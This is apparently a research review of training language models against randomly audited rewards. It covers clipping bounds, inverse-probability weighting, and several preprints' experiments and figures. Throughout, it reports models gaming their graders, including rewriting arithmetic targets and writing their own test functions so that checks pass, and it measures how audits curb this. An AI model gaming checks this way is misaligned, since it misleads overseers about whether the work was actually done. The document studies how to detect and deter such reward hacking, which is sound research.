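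By default, verl also clips the length of the critic's gradient to at most 1. This can bias the critic too, because minibatches with more audits than usual tend to have the longest gradients. For a critic with a single shared prediction and squared error, where the correct prediction is 1, the average step is zero at a prediction of about 0.94 with minibatches of 256 and 0.19 with minibatches of 32. A real network has a different gradient length, so these figures show only the direction of the error and its dependence on minibatch size.

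Methods without a critic avoid all of these problems. They include GRPO and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which, unlike GRPO, leaves each output's own reward out of its baseline. Neither method has value targets or value predictions to clip, and the final reward reaches every token at full weight.

They don't remove the noise, however. In groups of eight at p = 0.01, 92% of groups contain no audit and, without a cheap reward, produce no update. If one good output in a group is audited, RLOO gives it an advantage of 100 and each of the other seven −14.3, even if they are just as good. These errors cancel over many groups, but those of a clipped critic with λ = 0.95 do not.

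## What have training experiments with audited rewards shown?

Three preprints from September and October 2026 describe training language models with randomly audited rewards. All three use GRPO or RLOO, which have no critic, and none reports clipping rewards, so they don't test reward clipping or value clipping directly. They do measure how large scaled-up rewards affect training, and some runs happen to use the same rewards that clipping would have produced.

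### Rare large fines and frequent small ones

Wang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a proxy reward model of the same size. The average score of two larger reward models served as the expert score. An audit replaces the proxy score with the expert score and penalizes any gap between them beyond the tolerance. About a tenth of the starting model's outputs had a gap that large. All scores are in standard deviations.

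Wang and colleagues kept the audit rate times the fine at 1 in three of their schemes. They ran each scheme three times for 600 steps, with 512 outputs per step. Audits put the expert score into the training reward, so that score was no longer a neutral measure of quality. Instead, they had two separate judge models compare the final model's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts.

| Audit rate | Fine per unit of gap | Judge win rate | Capture index |
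|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.757 | −0.26 |

Across the three schemes with equal expected fines, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). Nearly all of that rise came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and raising the rate from 5% to 20% added only 0.005. The shape of the curve is uncertain because results varied much more from seed to seed at 5% than at 2% or 20%.

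Rare severe audits barely beat no audits, 0.672 against 0.666, but they halved the capture index. The penalties evidently reached the policy and reduced its gaming of the proxy, but the judges hardly preferred the resulting answers.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. Their RLOO code doesn't divide advantages by a standard deviation, so large fines aren't scaled down before the update. The lowest advantage was −28.7 at an audit rate of 2%, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits, and a few fined outputs dominated each update.

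If a tenth of the 512 outputs in a step exceed the tolerance at the start of training, auditing 2% of outputs leads to about one fine per step, and 36% of steps have no fine. Auditing 20% leads to about ten fines per step. In RLOO, a fine of 28 on one output also lowers the baseline of the other seven outputs for that prompt. This raises the advantage of each by 4, including any that have the same fault but were not audited.

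Noise isn't the only difference between the schemes, however. Suppose an output already past the tolerance gains one more unit of proxy score and no expert score. It earns 1 more if nobody audits it and loses the fine, F, if somebody does:

Average change in reward: (1 − p) × 1 − p × F = −p, when pF = 1

Gaming the proxy a little more therefore lowers the average reward by 0.02 at the 2% rate and by 0.2 at the 20% rate. Even when expected fines are equal, expected rewards differ because frequent audits also replace the proxy score more often. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of replacement alone, using audits that charge no fine. At a 5% rate, these audits raised the win rate by only 0.014, so the researchers concluded that fines cause most of the improvement. The test would be more informative at 20%, where audits replace four times as many scores.

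### What a clip at 10 would have done to the fines

The figures in this paragraph are calculated from the published design, not measured in an experiment. If the code had clipped rewards at 10, an audit could have lowered an output's reward by about 10 at most, since the expert score is small by comparison. The average penalty could then not have exceeded about 10p, where p is the audit rate, which is 0.2 at a 2% rate, 0.5 at 5% and 2 at 20%. The clip would start to act when the gap exceeded the tolerance by 0.2 at the 2% rate and by 2 at the 20% rate.

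The lowest advantages indicate which of these limits mattered. In the 2% runs, dividing 28.7 by the fine of 50 gives a gap of about 0.6 past the tolerance. In the 20% runs, dividing 7.5 by the fine of 5 gives about 1.5. A clip at 10 would therefore not have affected the 20% runs, but would have cut the largest fines in the 2% runs by more than half.

Clipping rewards at −10 would also have reversed the incentive for the worst outputs in the 2% runs. Once an audited reward reaches −10, more undeserved proxy score can't lower it further, but still raises the reward in the 98% of cases without an audit. Each extra unit would then raise the average reward by 0.98, whereas without the clip the average falls by 0.02.

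It is less clear whether the clip would have made the final model worse. The judges scored the 2% runs only 0.006 higher than runs with no audits, so there was little gain to lose on that measure, and smaller fines would have made the updates steadier. The capture index had fallen from 0.41 to 0.20, so there was more to lose there.

### Unbiased audits that cost accuracy

Li and colleagues tested inverse-probability weighting itself. In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task where a model can cheat by rewriting the target, they started a 3-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint that cheated in about a quarter of its outputs. They trained it for 40 steps of 256 outputs each. They audited each passing output with probability 0.28 and gave each caught cheat a reward of −5.94, so cheating earned −0.8 on average. They left out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which would have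 made the average gradient wrong.

They compared this with a method of their own, low-pass budgeted auditing, which never divides by a probability:

1. Sort the groups in the batch by how many of their outputs pass the routine test.
2. Audit every passing output in the group with the fewest passes, then move to the next group, until the audits have used a budget of 28% of the batch's passing outputs. If the next group doesn't fit, audit it with a probability that uses up the rest of the budget on average.
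3. Give every caught cheat −0.8.

The order matters because GRPO reinforces a cheat most when few others in its group pass. In a group of eight, an uncaught cheat's normalised advantage is 2.47 if it is the only pass, 0.94 if it is one of four and 0.35 if it is one of seven. The method is biased, since cheats in groups with many passes usually go uncaught, but a caught cheat's reward is never larger than its target.

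In all three seeds, both methods brought cheating below 1% of outputs over the last ten training steps. On 1,000 new problems, the models trained with inverse-probability weighting solved 6.1, 11.8 and 7.3 percentage points fewer than those trained with the other method. Some of the gap came from answers that hit the length limit, which made up 3.3% to 13.9% of answers with inverse-probability weighting and 0.2% to 1.6% with the other method. When those answers were allowed to run to twice the length, only 9 of 1,779 became correct. Among answers that finished, the gap was still 4.5 to 5.9 points.

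The two methods differ in which outputs they audit, how large the penalty is and whether they normalise advantages. Normalisation doesn't explain the gap. Li and colleagues evaluated low-pass auditing without normalisation on new problems for two seeds, and it beat inverse-probability weighting by even more, 14.0 and 9.4 points.

Sakib and colleagues' clearest evidence that noise caused the loss comes from their group-level correction. This correction is unbiased because it normalises the advantages before dividing by the audit probability, but it also ended 8.0 to 11.5 points behind low-pass auditing. A real full audit stayed within about two points of low-pass auditing in every seed. The average update was therefore fine, so the loss must come from the randomness around it.

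The size of the weights isn't the whole explanation either. In one further run, Li and colleagues kept the same group-level correction and expected number of audits but more often audited groups with few passes, where the noise mattered most. Audit probabilities could then fall to 0.1, giving some groups weights as high as 10, compared with 3.6 for every group before. Held-out accuracy still rose by 6.8 points, to 1.2 points below low-pass auditing. The run used a single seed, and choosing the probabilities took 5,250 expert labels on top of its budget of about 1,500.

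In the other environment, LeetCode programming problems, the group-level correction caused no detectable loss of accuracy. This is only weak evidence that the correction is harmless, because accuracy there hardly changed even when cheating was widespread.

### Runs that match a clipped reward

Li and colleagues also ran inverse-probability weighting with a milder target. Cheating was to earn 0.2 on average, the same as an honest failure, so a caught cheat received:

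1.2 + (0.2 − 1.2)/0.28 = −2.37

They ran it to study the target, but clipping the original −5.94 at 2.37 would have produced exactly the same rewards, because no other reward in the environment is larger than 1.2 in magnitude. The two runs therefore in effect compare two clipping bounds at one audit rate, with one seed each.

The table compares them with two bounds that nobody ran as experiments. Only the last column is measured, and the others are calculated. An honest failure receives a reward of 0.2 throughout.

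| Clipping bound | Caught cheat's reward | Average reward for cheating | Standard deviation | Cheating in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.94 | −0.80 | 3.2 | 0.82% |
| 5 | −5 | −0.54 | 2.8 | no run |
| 2.37 | −2.37 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 14.73% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.44 | 0.9 | no run |

At 2.37, the smallest deterring bound here, cheating fell from about 25% of outputs but was still at nearly 15% when training ended.

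Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 also cuts the pass reward to 1, so cheating would earn 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × (−1) = 0.44, more than twice the reward for an honest failure. The closest experiment audited whole groups at random in Countdown-Code and gave caught cheats −0.8 without dividing by the audit rate. Cheating earned 0.64 on average, and 50.12% of late outputs were cheats (one seed, with normalised advantages). A clip at 1 would fall between that run and the one at 2.37, so cheating would probably have persisted.

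In the LeetCode runs, a 4-billion-parameter model could cheat by writing its own test function, which the grader then ran. A pass earned 3.5 and a well-formed failure earned 0.5. One set of runs used random audits at a 33% rate and gave caught cheats a flat −2.5. Inverse-probability weighting with the same target would have given a caught cheat −14.7, so the rewards in these runs are the same as if weighted rewards had been clipped at a minimum of −2.5.

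Cheating in those runs earned 1.52 on average, three times the reward for failing honestly. Over the last ten steps, it made up 45.6% to 55.8% of outputs in three seeds, compared with 53.4% in a run with no audits, so the audits had no apparent effect on cheating. But these runs also divided by the group's standard deviation, which would have limited the effect of the full −14.7 penalty too, and no run used that penalty for comparison.

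### Group normalisation as a cap

When Li and colleagues kept the −5.94 in Countdown-Code but restored that division, the cheating rate over the last ten steps was 19.06%, compared with 0.82% without the division (one seed each). This result is consistent with the division's limit of −2.47 on advantages in a group of eight.

The division resembles clipping but isn't a test of it. A clip leaves small rewards alone, whereas the division rescales every group, including those with no audit, and its limit depends on the number of outputs in the group. The capped run also got more answers right during training (42.54% against 38.71%), but this isn't evidence of a benefit from the cap alone, because the division also changes how much weight easy and hard prompts get.

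Low-pass auditing failed on LeetCode at a lower budget, when only 10% of passing outputs were audited. In two seeds, 40.2% and 45.0% of late outputs were cheats. Li and colleagues then tried two ways of strengthening the correction, with one seed each, and the results depended on where the extra size was added.

Lowering a caught cheat's reward from −2.5 to −11.5 before normalisation worked only briefly. Cheating fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, rose to 10.2% by the end, and reached 44.9% within ten steps when training continued with a fresh optimiser. Multiplying the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 after normalisation reduced cheating late in training to 0.04%, with a third of the method's usual number of audits.

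The successful run multiplied after the cap, which is the same order as clipping an expert score before dividing it by p.

### A correction that ignores the audit weight

Moya and colleagues kept the audits out of the reward altogether. In their digit-replacement task, where the verifier checks only the last two digits, each training round has two steps:

1. Take an ordinary GRPO step on the verifier's reward, using 16 sampled outputs.
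2. From the audits, estimate the direction in parameter space that makes accepted wrong answers more likely, and move the model the opposite way.

Each wrong answer that the verifier accepted and an audit found enters the estimate with weight 1/p. The method also removes the part of the direction that would change how often the verifier accepts answers, a step called projection. The results below are for a model with half a billion parameters after 20 rounds, averaged over five seeds.

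| Audit rate | Correct, with projection | Correct, without projection | Accepted but wrong, with projection | Accepted but wrong, without projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 93.9% | 97.2% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| 0.25 | 95.2% | 96.1% | 4.4% | 3.4% |

Without any correction, training ended with 2.2% of answers correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run instead of about 293 and lowered accuracy very little. The differences between audit rates are mostly within the variation between seeds, and each final test used only 128 outputs.

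The experiment never exposed the model to large scaled numbers, so the result is less encouraging for small audit rates than it looks. Before applying the correction, the code resets the correction's length to that of the optimiser's own step, or to a fixed minimum if that step is very short. Multiplying every audited answer by 4 makes the estimated direction four times longer, but resetting the length removes that factor, so the update would have been the same with a weight of 1 or with any clip on the weight. The audit rate affects only how good the direction is and how many rounds contain an audited wrong answer.

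At an audit rate of 0.25, a run had about 3.6 audits per round, which was evidently enough on this task. Moya and colleagues warn that small audit probabilities make the estimate noisy, so a single correction may fail to push against wrong answers. A correction of fixed length is never huge, but it isn't correct on average, because one audited mistake triggers as large a step as ten.

The approach has not transferred well so far. When Li and colleagues tried it in Countdown-Code, the original rule ruined the policy within one step. With an adapted version, cheating rose to 64.8% of late outputs, compared with 15.2% for the same version without projection. These were single runs of a modified method, and training updated all the model's parameters rather than a small adapter.

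### Too noisy or too weak?

Large scaled rewards seem to harm training. The strongest evidence is from Countdown-Code, where a full audit and an unbiased estimate of it are meant to give the same average update, but final accuracy differs by 8 to 12 points. The fines experiment is weaker evidence because its rare and frequent audits differ in average reward as well as in noise.

A clip would not necessarily have helped. In Countdown-Code, the reward of −2.37 has half the standard deviation of the reward of −5.94, so if only noise mattered, the run with −2.37 should have learned more. Instead, it ended with 36.56% of training answers correct, against 38.71% for the run with −5.94, and with 18 times as much cheating. These are single seeds, and the gap in correct answers is small, but the results show no sign of the gain a clip is supposed to produce. Auditing everything, or auditing the right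 groups, recovered the accuracy while keeping cheating under 1%.

Li and colleagues clipped the gradient norm to 1 in every run, which probably shrinks the updates with the most caught cheats. Their results for inverse-probability weighting may therefore understate how much an unclipped correction can achieve, or how much damage its noise can cause.

The audit rates are also high for audits done by experts. A rate of 28% multiplies a correction by 3.6, and in Countdown-Code it caught about 18 cheats in the first batch. At a 1% rate, the same target would require a reward of −198.8 for a caught cheat, and the first batch would contain 0.65 caught cheats on average. The standard deviation of the reward for one cheat would rise from 3.2 to 19.9. Only the runs with fines at a 2% audit rate come near these conditions, and those runs barely improved on no audits.

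A single search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that varies both the clipping bound and the audit rate, though one may exist. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* varied the bound without audits, and Wang and colleagues varied the audit rate without clipping. The two Countdown-Code runs whose rewards happen to match a clipped and an unclipped reward both used an audit rate of 28%.

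## Can the clipping bound be set from the audit rate?

The clipping bound can be only partly set from the audit rate. The audit rate and the expert's scale determine the smallest bound that never cuts a correct reward. A bound that also reduces noise depends on how many audits the training averages over, and after a few dozen audits the two bounds are almost the same. Without an experiment that varies the bound and the audit rate together, a team has to calculate both bounds.

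### The bound that loses nothing

The largest correct value of a plain scaled audit reward is the largest score divided by the smallest audit rate:

C = (largest |r|) / (smallest p)

For expert scores between −1 and 1 and an audit rate p of 0.01, the clipping bound C is 100. A pipeline that also uses a proxy reward w may need a higher bound. If w and the expert score r both lie between −1 and 1, the reward w + (r − w)/p can reach 2/p − 1 in absolute value, which is 199. If both lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 100 is still enough.

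This bound never changes a correct reward, so it removes no noise, and the standard deviation for a score of 1 stays at 9.95. It only limits the effect of errors. If an expert types 10 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scaled reward at p = 0.01 is 1,000, and the clip cuts it to 100.

A single bound is a weaker guard when audit rates differ. If the code audits some outputs half the time and others 1% of the time, the bound is still 100, so a score mistyped as 10 on a frequently audited output becomes 20 and passes through. Dividing the largest score by each output's own audit rate gives that output a bound of 2, which catches the error. Clipping the score before the division has the same effect and is simpler. A fixed bound of 100 also catches a wrongly recorded audit probability, which the other two methods miss because they use the recorded value. A team can use both a score clip and a fixed bound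 without losing any correct reward.

The code should calculate C from the current audit rate instead of reading a number from a settings file, because the rate can change during a run. If the code divides rewards by a running standard deviation before clipping, it has to divide C by the same number.

### The bound with the least error

A lower bound trades bias for noise, and in a simple case the best trade has an exact formula. Suppose every one of n outputs in a batch deserves the same positive score r, and the clip cuts each audited reward from r/p to C. The batch's average reward is then an estimate of r. Its mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

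Error = (r − pC)² + C²p(1 − p)/n

Raising C shrinks the first term and increases the second. The error is smallest where its derivative with respect to C is zero:

−2p(r − pC) + 2Cp(1 − p)/n = 0

Solving for C, and using |r| to cover negative scores, gives:

C = (|r|/p) × np/(np + 1 − p)

The first factor is the no-loss bound. The second is the share of the reward that survives, and at low audit rates it depends almost entirely on np, the expected audits. The error at this bound is r²(1 − p)/(np + 1 − p), compared with r²(1 − p)/(np) without a clip. For p = 0.01 and r = 1:

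| Expected audits | Batch size | Least-error bound | Share of reward kept | Error with this clip | Error with no clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.2 | 9% | 0.91 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 91 | 91% | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 99 | 99% | 0.0098 | 0.0099 |

In the top row, the clip cuts the error to about a tenth of its unclipped value, but mostly by removing the audits' effect. A reward of 0 for every output would have an error of 1, only slightly more than the clip's 0.91. Whenever a batch has fewer than 1 − p expected audits, any bound gives a lower error than no clip, even a bound of 0, which discards the audits. A low error in one tiny batch is therefore a poor reason to clip.

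With more audits, fewer bounds help. At ten expected audits, only bounds between 82 and 100 give a lower error than no clipping, and at twenty the range starts at 91. The bound of 10 that is common in PPO code gives the lowest error for a batch of 11 outputs. In a batch of 2,000, it gives an error of 0.81, compared with 0.05 without clipping.

### Rescaling does the same job

When all scores are equal, multiplying every audited reward by np/(np + 1 − p) gives the same values as clipping at the bound that minimizes error. With ten expected audits (np = 10), both methods reduce a reward of 100 to about 91.

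Clipping and rescaling differ when scores vary. Suppose half of 1,000 outputs deserve 1 and half deserve 0.2, with p = 0.01. The scaled rewards are 100 and 20. The best clip, at about 83, leaves the 20 unchanged and reduces the ratio between rewards for good and poor outputs from 5 to about 4.2. The best rescaling multiplies both rewards by 0.875, giving 87.5 and 17.5, and keeps the ratio at 5. The squared error in the average reward is 0.043 with the clip, 0.045 with the rescaling and 0.051 with neither. The clip has slightly less error, but the rescaling preserves the expert's relative scores, which seems more important than a difference of 0.002.

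If audits are the only source of reward, rescaling amounts to lowering the learning rate, so a team that tunes its learning rate has already made this trade-off.

### Rare faults

The n in the formula counts outputs that deserve the same reward. For a rare fault, that is far fewer than the whole batch.

The fault from earlier sections passes the automatic check (w = 1) but deserves −1. The formula applies to the correction (r − w)/p, with the gap of 2 in place of |r|. If 20 outputs in a batch of 2,000 contain the fault and experts audit 1% of outputs, the expected number of audits among the 20 is 0.2, so the least-error bound on the correction is 200 × 0.2/1.19, or about 34. Outputs with the fault then get an average reward of 1 − 0.01 × 34 = 0.66, while an honest failure gets 0.

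The correction has to exceed 100 before cheating earns less than failing honestly. The bound that minimizes error in the reward estimate exceeds 100 only if the batch has at least about one expected audit of that particular fault. With fewer expected audits, cheating earns more than failing honestly under that bound.

### Why the bound should rise

Audit noise averages out over many training steps because the audits in one step are independent of those in the next. The bias from clipping doesn't average out, because it has the same sign every time.

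Suppose each step has 100 outputs, the audit rate p is 0.01 and every score is 1. After one step, the mean squared error is 0.50 if the scaled scores are clipped at 50 and 0.99 if they are not clipped. When the estimates are averaged over three steps, both errors are about 0.33. Over 100 steps, the clipped estimate still has an error of 0.25, nearly all of it from bias, while the unclipped estimate has an error of 0.01.

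Replacing np in the formula with A, the number of audits expected so far, gives a bound that rises during training. In this example, it starts at 50 and passes 90 after ten steps. With 2,000 outputs per step, A is already 20 after the first step, so the bound starts at 95 and has little room to rise.

The argument has two weak points. Noise averages out only over steps in which the policy changes little, since an audit from 500 steps ago scored the outputs of a different policy. A large bad update can also do lasting harm, because the damaged policy produces the outputs for the next batch. Both are reasons to want less noise early in training. The drawback of a rising bound is that the audit reward grows relative to any drift penalty during the run.

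### Published thresholds

Researchers who estimate averages from weighted data face the same choice, and many tune the cap. Lichtenberg and colleagues, who capped weights from above and below, say they lack a mechanism for choosing the two constants. Other researchers have proposed rules that could be applied to audits.

Ionides introduced the ordinary upper cap, here called ω, in 2008 under the name truncated importance sampling. In *Distilling Importance Sampling*, Prangle (2019) uses it while training a network to approximate a probability distribution. He chooses ω automatically so that the largest weight is at most a tenth of the total. If no value of ω achieves this, he sets it to the smallest positive weight.

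With a single audit rate p, this rule never changes anything. All the positive weights equal 1/p, so with ten or more audits each weight is at most a tenth of the total. With fewer than ten, no threshold can meet that limit, and the rule falls back to a threshold of 1/p, which clips nothing. With unequal rates, the rule clips severely. If a batch has 20 audits with a weight of 2 and one with a weight of 100, ω is 4.4, and the audit of the rarely checked output loses 96% of its weight.

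Prangle accepts the bias partly because he expects truncation to become extremely rare near the best solution. His weights compare the network's distribution with the target, so they become more equal as the network improves. An audit weight stays at 1/p however good the model gets, so this reason for accepting the bias doesn't apply to audits.

Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2019), in *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data*, derive a threshold from the probability of seeing each label. Their learner has m examples and sees the label of example x with a known probability Q₀(x), which corresponds to the audit rate. It chooses from a finite set of classifiers, H, which has |H| members, and δ is the accepted probability that the error guarantee fails. The threshold is the smallest M, of at least 1, that satisfies:

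2M log(|H|/δ)/m ≥ probability that an example's weight, 1/Q₀(x), exceeds M

This choice minimises an upper limit on the classifier's error when training uses clipped weights and a penalty on large squared losses.

With a single audit rate, every weight is 1/p. If M is below 1/p, the right-hand side is 1, and the condition holds once M reaches m/(2 log(|H|/δ)). If M is at least 1/p, the right-hand side is 0 and the condition always holds. The threshold is therefore the smaller of 1/p and m/(2 log(|H|/δ)), but never below 1. It grows with the amount of data until it reaches 1/p, the no-loss value, when the expected number of audits, mp, equals 2 log(|H|/δ). With 1,000 classifiers and δ = 0.05, that is about 20 audits.

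However, Yan and colleagues drop any example whose weight exceeds the threshold instead of reducing the weight. With a single audit rate, this rule discards every audited example below about 20 expected audits and keeps them all at full weight above that. With unequal rates, it can discard one group. Suppose the code audits 900 of 1,000 outputs at a rate of 0.5 and the other 100 at 0.01. The threshold is then about 5, and the rule drops any audit from the second group until that group alone has about 20 expected audits.

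The 20 is only an illustration, since nobody can list the policies that a language model might learn. If we counted every setting of a billion 32-bit parameters as a separate member of H, the requirement would be about 44 billion audits.

Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026), in *Clipped or Unclipped?*, study clipped gradients and balance the bias from clipping against the risk of a rare large error. Their threshold grows with the number of samples, N. In the version that assumes only a finite variance, it is proportional to √(N/log(4/δ)), multiplied by the typical size of the gradient (its root mean square). A plain scaled audit reward has a root mean square of |r|/√p, so the same rule applied to rewards gives, apart from a numerical constant:

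C = (|r|/p) × √(Np/log(4/δ))

For δ = 0.05, this reaches the no-loss bound at about 4.4 expected audits.

All of these calculations except Prangle's depend on the expected number of audits, and they reach the no-loss bound, or come within about 10% of it, at between 4 and 20 audits. A whole training run has far more. Wang and colleagues' runs with a 2% audit rate had about 6,100 each. But a policy learns many different things, and the expected number of audits for a rare kind of output can still be close to zero.

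### Evidence from clipped weights and gradients

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested methods for estimating what a targeting rule, such as one for sending discount offers, would have earned if a company had used it. The methods used logs of a different rule's decisions and weighted each decision by the inverse of its probability. When every probability was at least 0.02, no weight could exceed 50, and clipping didn't help because the weights were already within bounds. When the minimum probability was 0.005, weights could reach 200, and clipping reduced the median relative error from 0.111 to 0.090.

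The null result therefore comes from a test where no values exceeded the clipping bound, so it provides little evidence about clipping when some do. The improvement at the lower minimum is evidence for clipping, but the weights in that test varied between records, whereas a single audit rate gives every audited record the same weight.

Suvorikova and colleagues tested a fixed threshold over runs of increasing length. They trained a small model to predict clicks from about 12.4 million logged displays, weighted to resemble data from a site that picks items at random. The largest weight was 12,500. They clipped the gradients rather than the weights, using a threshold of 5 chosen on separate validation runs. They then measured the error on a second log, from a period when the site did pick items at random, and compared runs at the 95th percentile of error, near the worst.

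| Training steps | Clipped error divided by unclipped error |
|---|---|
| Length used to choose the threshold | 0.63 |
| 4.2 million | 0.79 |
| 33.6 million | 1.89 |

The clip reduced the error by more than a third at first, but from 8.4 million steps on it was reliably worse than no clip. At 4.2 million steps, a threshold of 10 was the best of those tried, with a ratio of 0.67, and aggressive clipping was substantially worse than none.

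This pattern agrees with the arithmetic. Clipping reduces the noise, which causes most of the error in a short run, but when the noise is lopsided, as audit noise is, clipping also shifts the point where training settles. In a long run, most of the remaining error comes from that shift. The experiment is the closest direct evidence for a bound that depends on the length of training, but its model had only 36 parameters and its training data was fixed, whereas a policy's outputs change as it learns.

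They also prove that the bias can disappear if the threshold grows with the length of the run, N. If the noise has a finite average fourth power, the threshold can be N raised to any power between 1/6 and 1/2. At a power of 1/3, a run 100 times as long gets a threshold 4.6 times as high. The proof covers a simple linear model in which the code clips the noise separately from the signal, which real training code can't do. It also uses one threshold for the whole run, so it supports higher thresholds for longer runs but doesn't show whether raising the threshold during a run works.

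### Scaling only the gap

A team can avoid most of this tradeoff by making the scaled numbers smaller. For example, the form with a proxy reward w divides only the gap r − w by p.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, give the variance for the case where the audit itself is noisy. If repeated audits of the same output would vary around r with variance s², then:

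Variance = s²/p + (r − w)²(1 − p)/p

The second term is the variance given earlier for the form with a cheap reward. Improving the cheap reward w does not reduce the first term, so an inconsistent expert still adds noise.

Scaling the gap is less noisy than plain scaling if the average of (r − w)² over the batch is smaller than the average of r². With scores of 0 and 1, this happens when the cheap check is wrong less often than the model is right. If 60% of outputs are good and the check is wrong on 10%, scaling the gap cuts the variance from the choice of audits to a sixth of what it is under plain scaling. If only 5% are good and the check is still wrong on 10%, scaling the gap doubles that variance. Plain scaling may therefore be less noisy early in training on a hard task.

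A pipeline with no cheap reward can use a constant as w, such as the average expert score from earlier audits. If half the outputs score 1 and half score 0, setting w to 0.5 roughly halves the variance. An audited good output then receives 50.5 and an audited bad one −49.5, and the no-loss bound falls from 100 to 50.5. w has to be fixed before the current audits, because a w that depends on them can bias the average. Meng and colleagues freeze their predictor for this reason.

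Their experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching and reading. To measure an action's value, they returned to that point in the episode, tried an alternative and compared the final scores. Replaying every action would take too much computation, so a predictor estimated each action's value. Replays of a random subset served as audits and corrected the predictions, with each correction divided by the probability that its action was replayed. On MuSiQue, a multi-step question set, the combined method got both the answer and the full supporting evidence right 36.8% of the time, compared with 35.0% for scaled replays without the predictor and 34.5% for the predictor without corrections.

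These gaps are about one to two standard deviations between seeds, with eight seeds per method, so the support is moderate. A predictor that Meng and colleagues deliberately weakened did no better than using no predictor (35.1% against 35.2%). This fits the formula, because a poor w need not reduce the gap.

The benefit was larger in Li's benchmark. On datasets where the true answer was known, the plain weighted estimate had a relative error of 0.057, compared with 0.030 for an estimate that weighted only the gap between outcome and prediction. When Li made the prediction model cruder on one of those datasets, the second estimate's error rose from 0.037 to 0.049, still below the plain estimate's 0.058.

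### A floor under the audit rate

The no-loss bound depends on the smallest audit rate, so raising that rate lowers the bound without adding bias. A minimum rate of 0.05 caps the weight at 20 but requires more audits of outputs that look fine.

The total number of audits doesn't need to rise. Meng and colleagues derive the allocation of audits that minimises the noise in the update for a given budget. If all audits cost the same and all outputs affect the update equally, the audit rate should be proportional to the square root of the expected squared gap.

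Suppose 100 of 2,000 outputs look suspicious, and the proxy reward is wrong by 1 on half of these and on 1% of the rest. Auditing the two groups at rates of 0.5 and 0.01 takes 69 audits on average. The suspicious outputs are 50 times as likely to have a wrong reward, but the audit rate that minimizes variance grows with the square root of that likelihood. The code should therefore audit them only about seven times as often, at rates of roughly 0.19 and 0.026. With the same average number of audits, this roughly halves the variance and lowers the no-loss bound from 100 to 38. It also catches fewer errors per batch, about 10 instead of 25, and makes a larger correction for each one on average.

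A floor is still useful with this rule, because a predicted gap that is wrongly close to zero would push the audit rate toward zero and the weight toward infinity. Meng and colleagues compared four floors on MuSiQue.

| Smallest replay probability | Weight at the 99th percentile | Variance relative to the 0.05 floor | Correct with full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49.7 | 1.03 | 35.7% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.00 | 36.8% |
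| 0.10 | 10 | 0.92 | 36.9% |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.46 | 36.2% |

The last row had twice the replay budget, so it isn't a fair comparison, and it didn't do best despite having the lowest variance. Among the other three, which had equal budgets, raising the floor from 0.02 to 0.05 gained about one point, roughly one standard deviation between seeds, and raising it again gave no clear gain. The results suggest that avoiding the most extreme weights helps slightly, and that a higher floor does little harm within this range.

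The floor on the audit probability has to apply when the code decides whether to audit. Raising only the probability used in the division, as medical statisticians often do, has the same effect as clipping. The recorded probabilities also need to be accurate. In Li's benchmark, the weighted estimate was off by more than 10% in 6.3% of test settings when it used the exact probabilities, and in 37% to 63% of settings when it used estimated ones.

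### Training on audited outputs alone

The code can also leave unaudited outputs out of the update and average over the audited ones. With a single audit rate, the audited outputs are a random sample of the batch, so their average update is correct in expectation for the whole batch, as long as at least one output is audited. Each audited output receives its raw score, r, and clipping at 1 or 10 never changes a score between −1 and 1.

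The division by p still happens, but in the averaging step, after any reward clip. Dividing a sum by 20 audited outputs instead of 2,000 sampled ones makes each audited output count a hundred times as much. Dividing by the actual number of audits also removes the noise from the varying number of audits per batch. If every output scores 1, the average reward is exactly 1, whereas plain scaling gives 0.5 for a batch with half the expected audits and 2 for one with twice as many.

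The update remains noisy because it has only about 20 outputs to learn from. Any drift penalty still needs an average over the full batch. Group baselines stop working at low audit rates because two audited outputs rarely share a prompt. The code therefore needs another baseline, such as a running average of expert scores, and it has to skip batches with no audits.

If audit rates differ, the audited outputs are no longer a fair sample, so each needs a weight of 1/p again. The code can divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the batch size, which introduces a bias that shrinks as audits accumulate. In Li's benchmark, this change alone reduced the plain estimate's error from 0.057 to 0.042 on the datasets with known answers.
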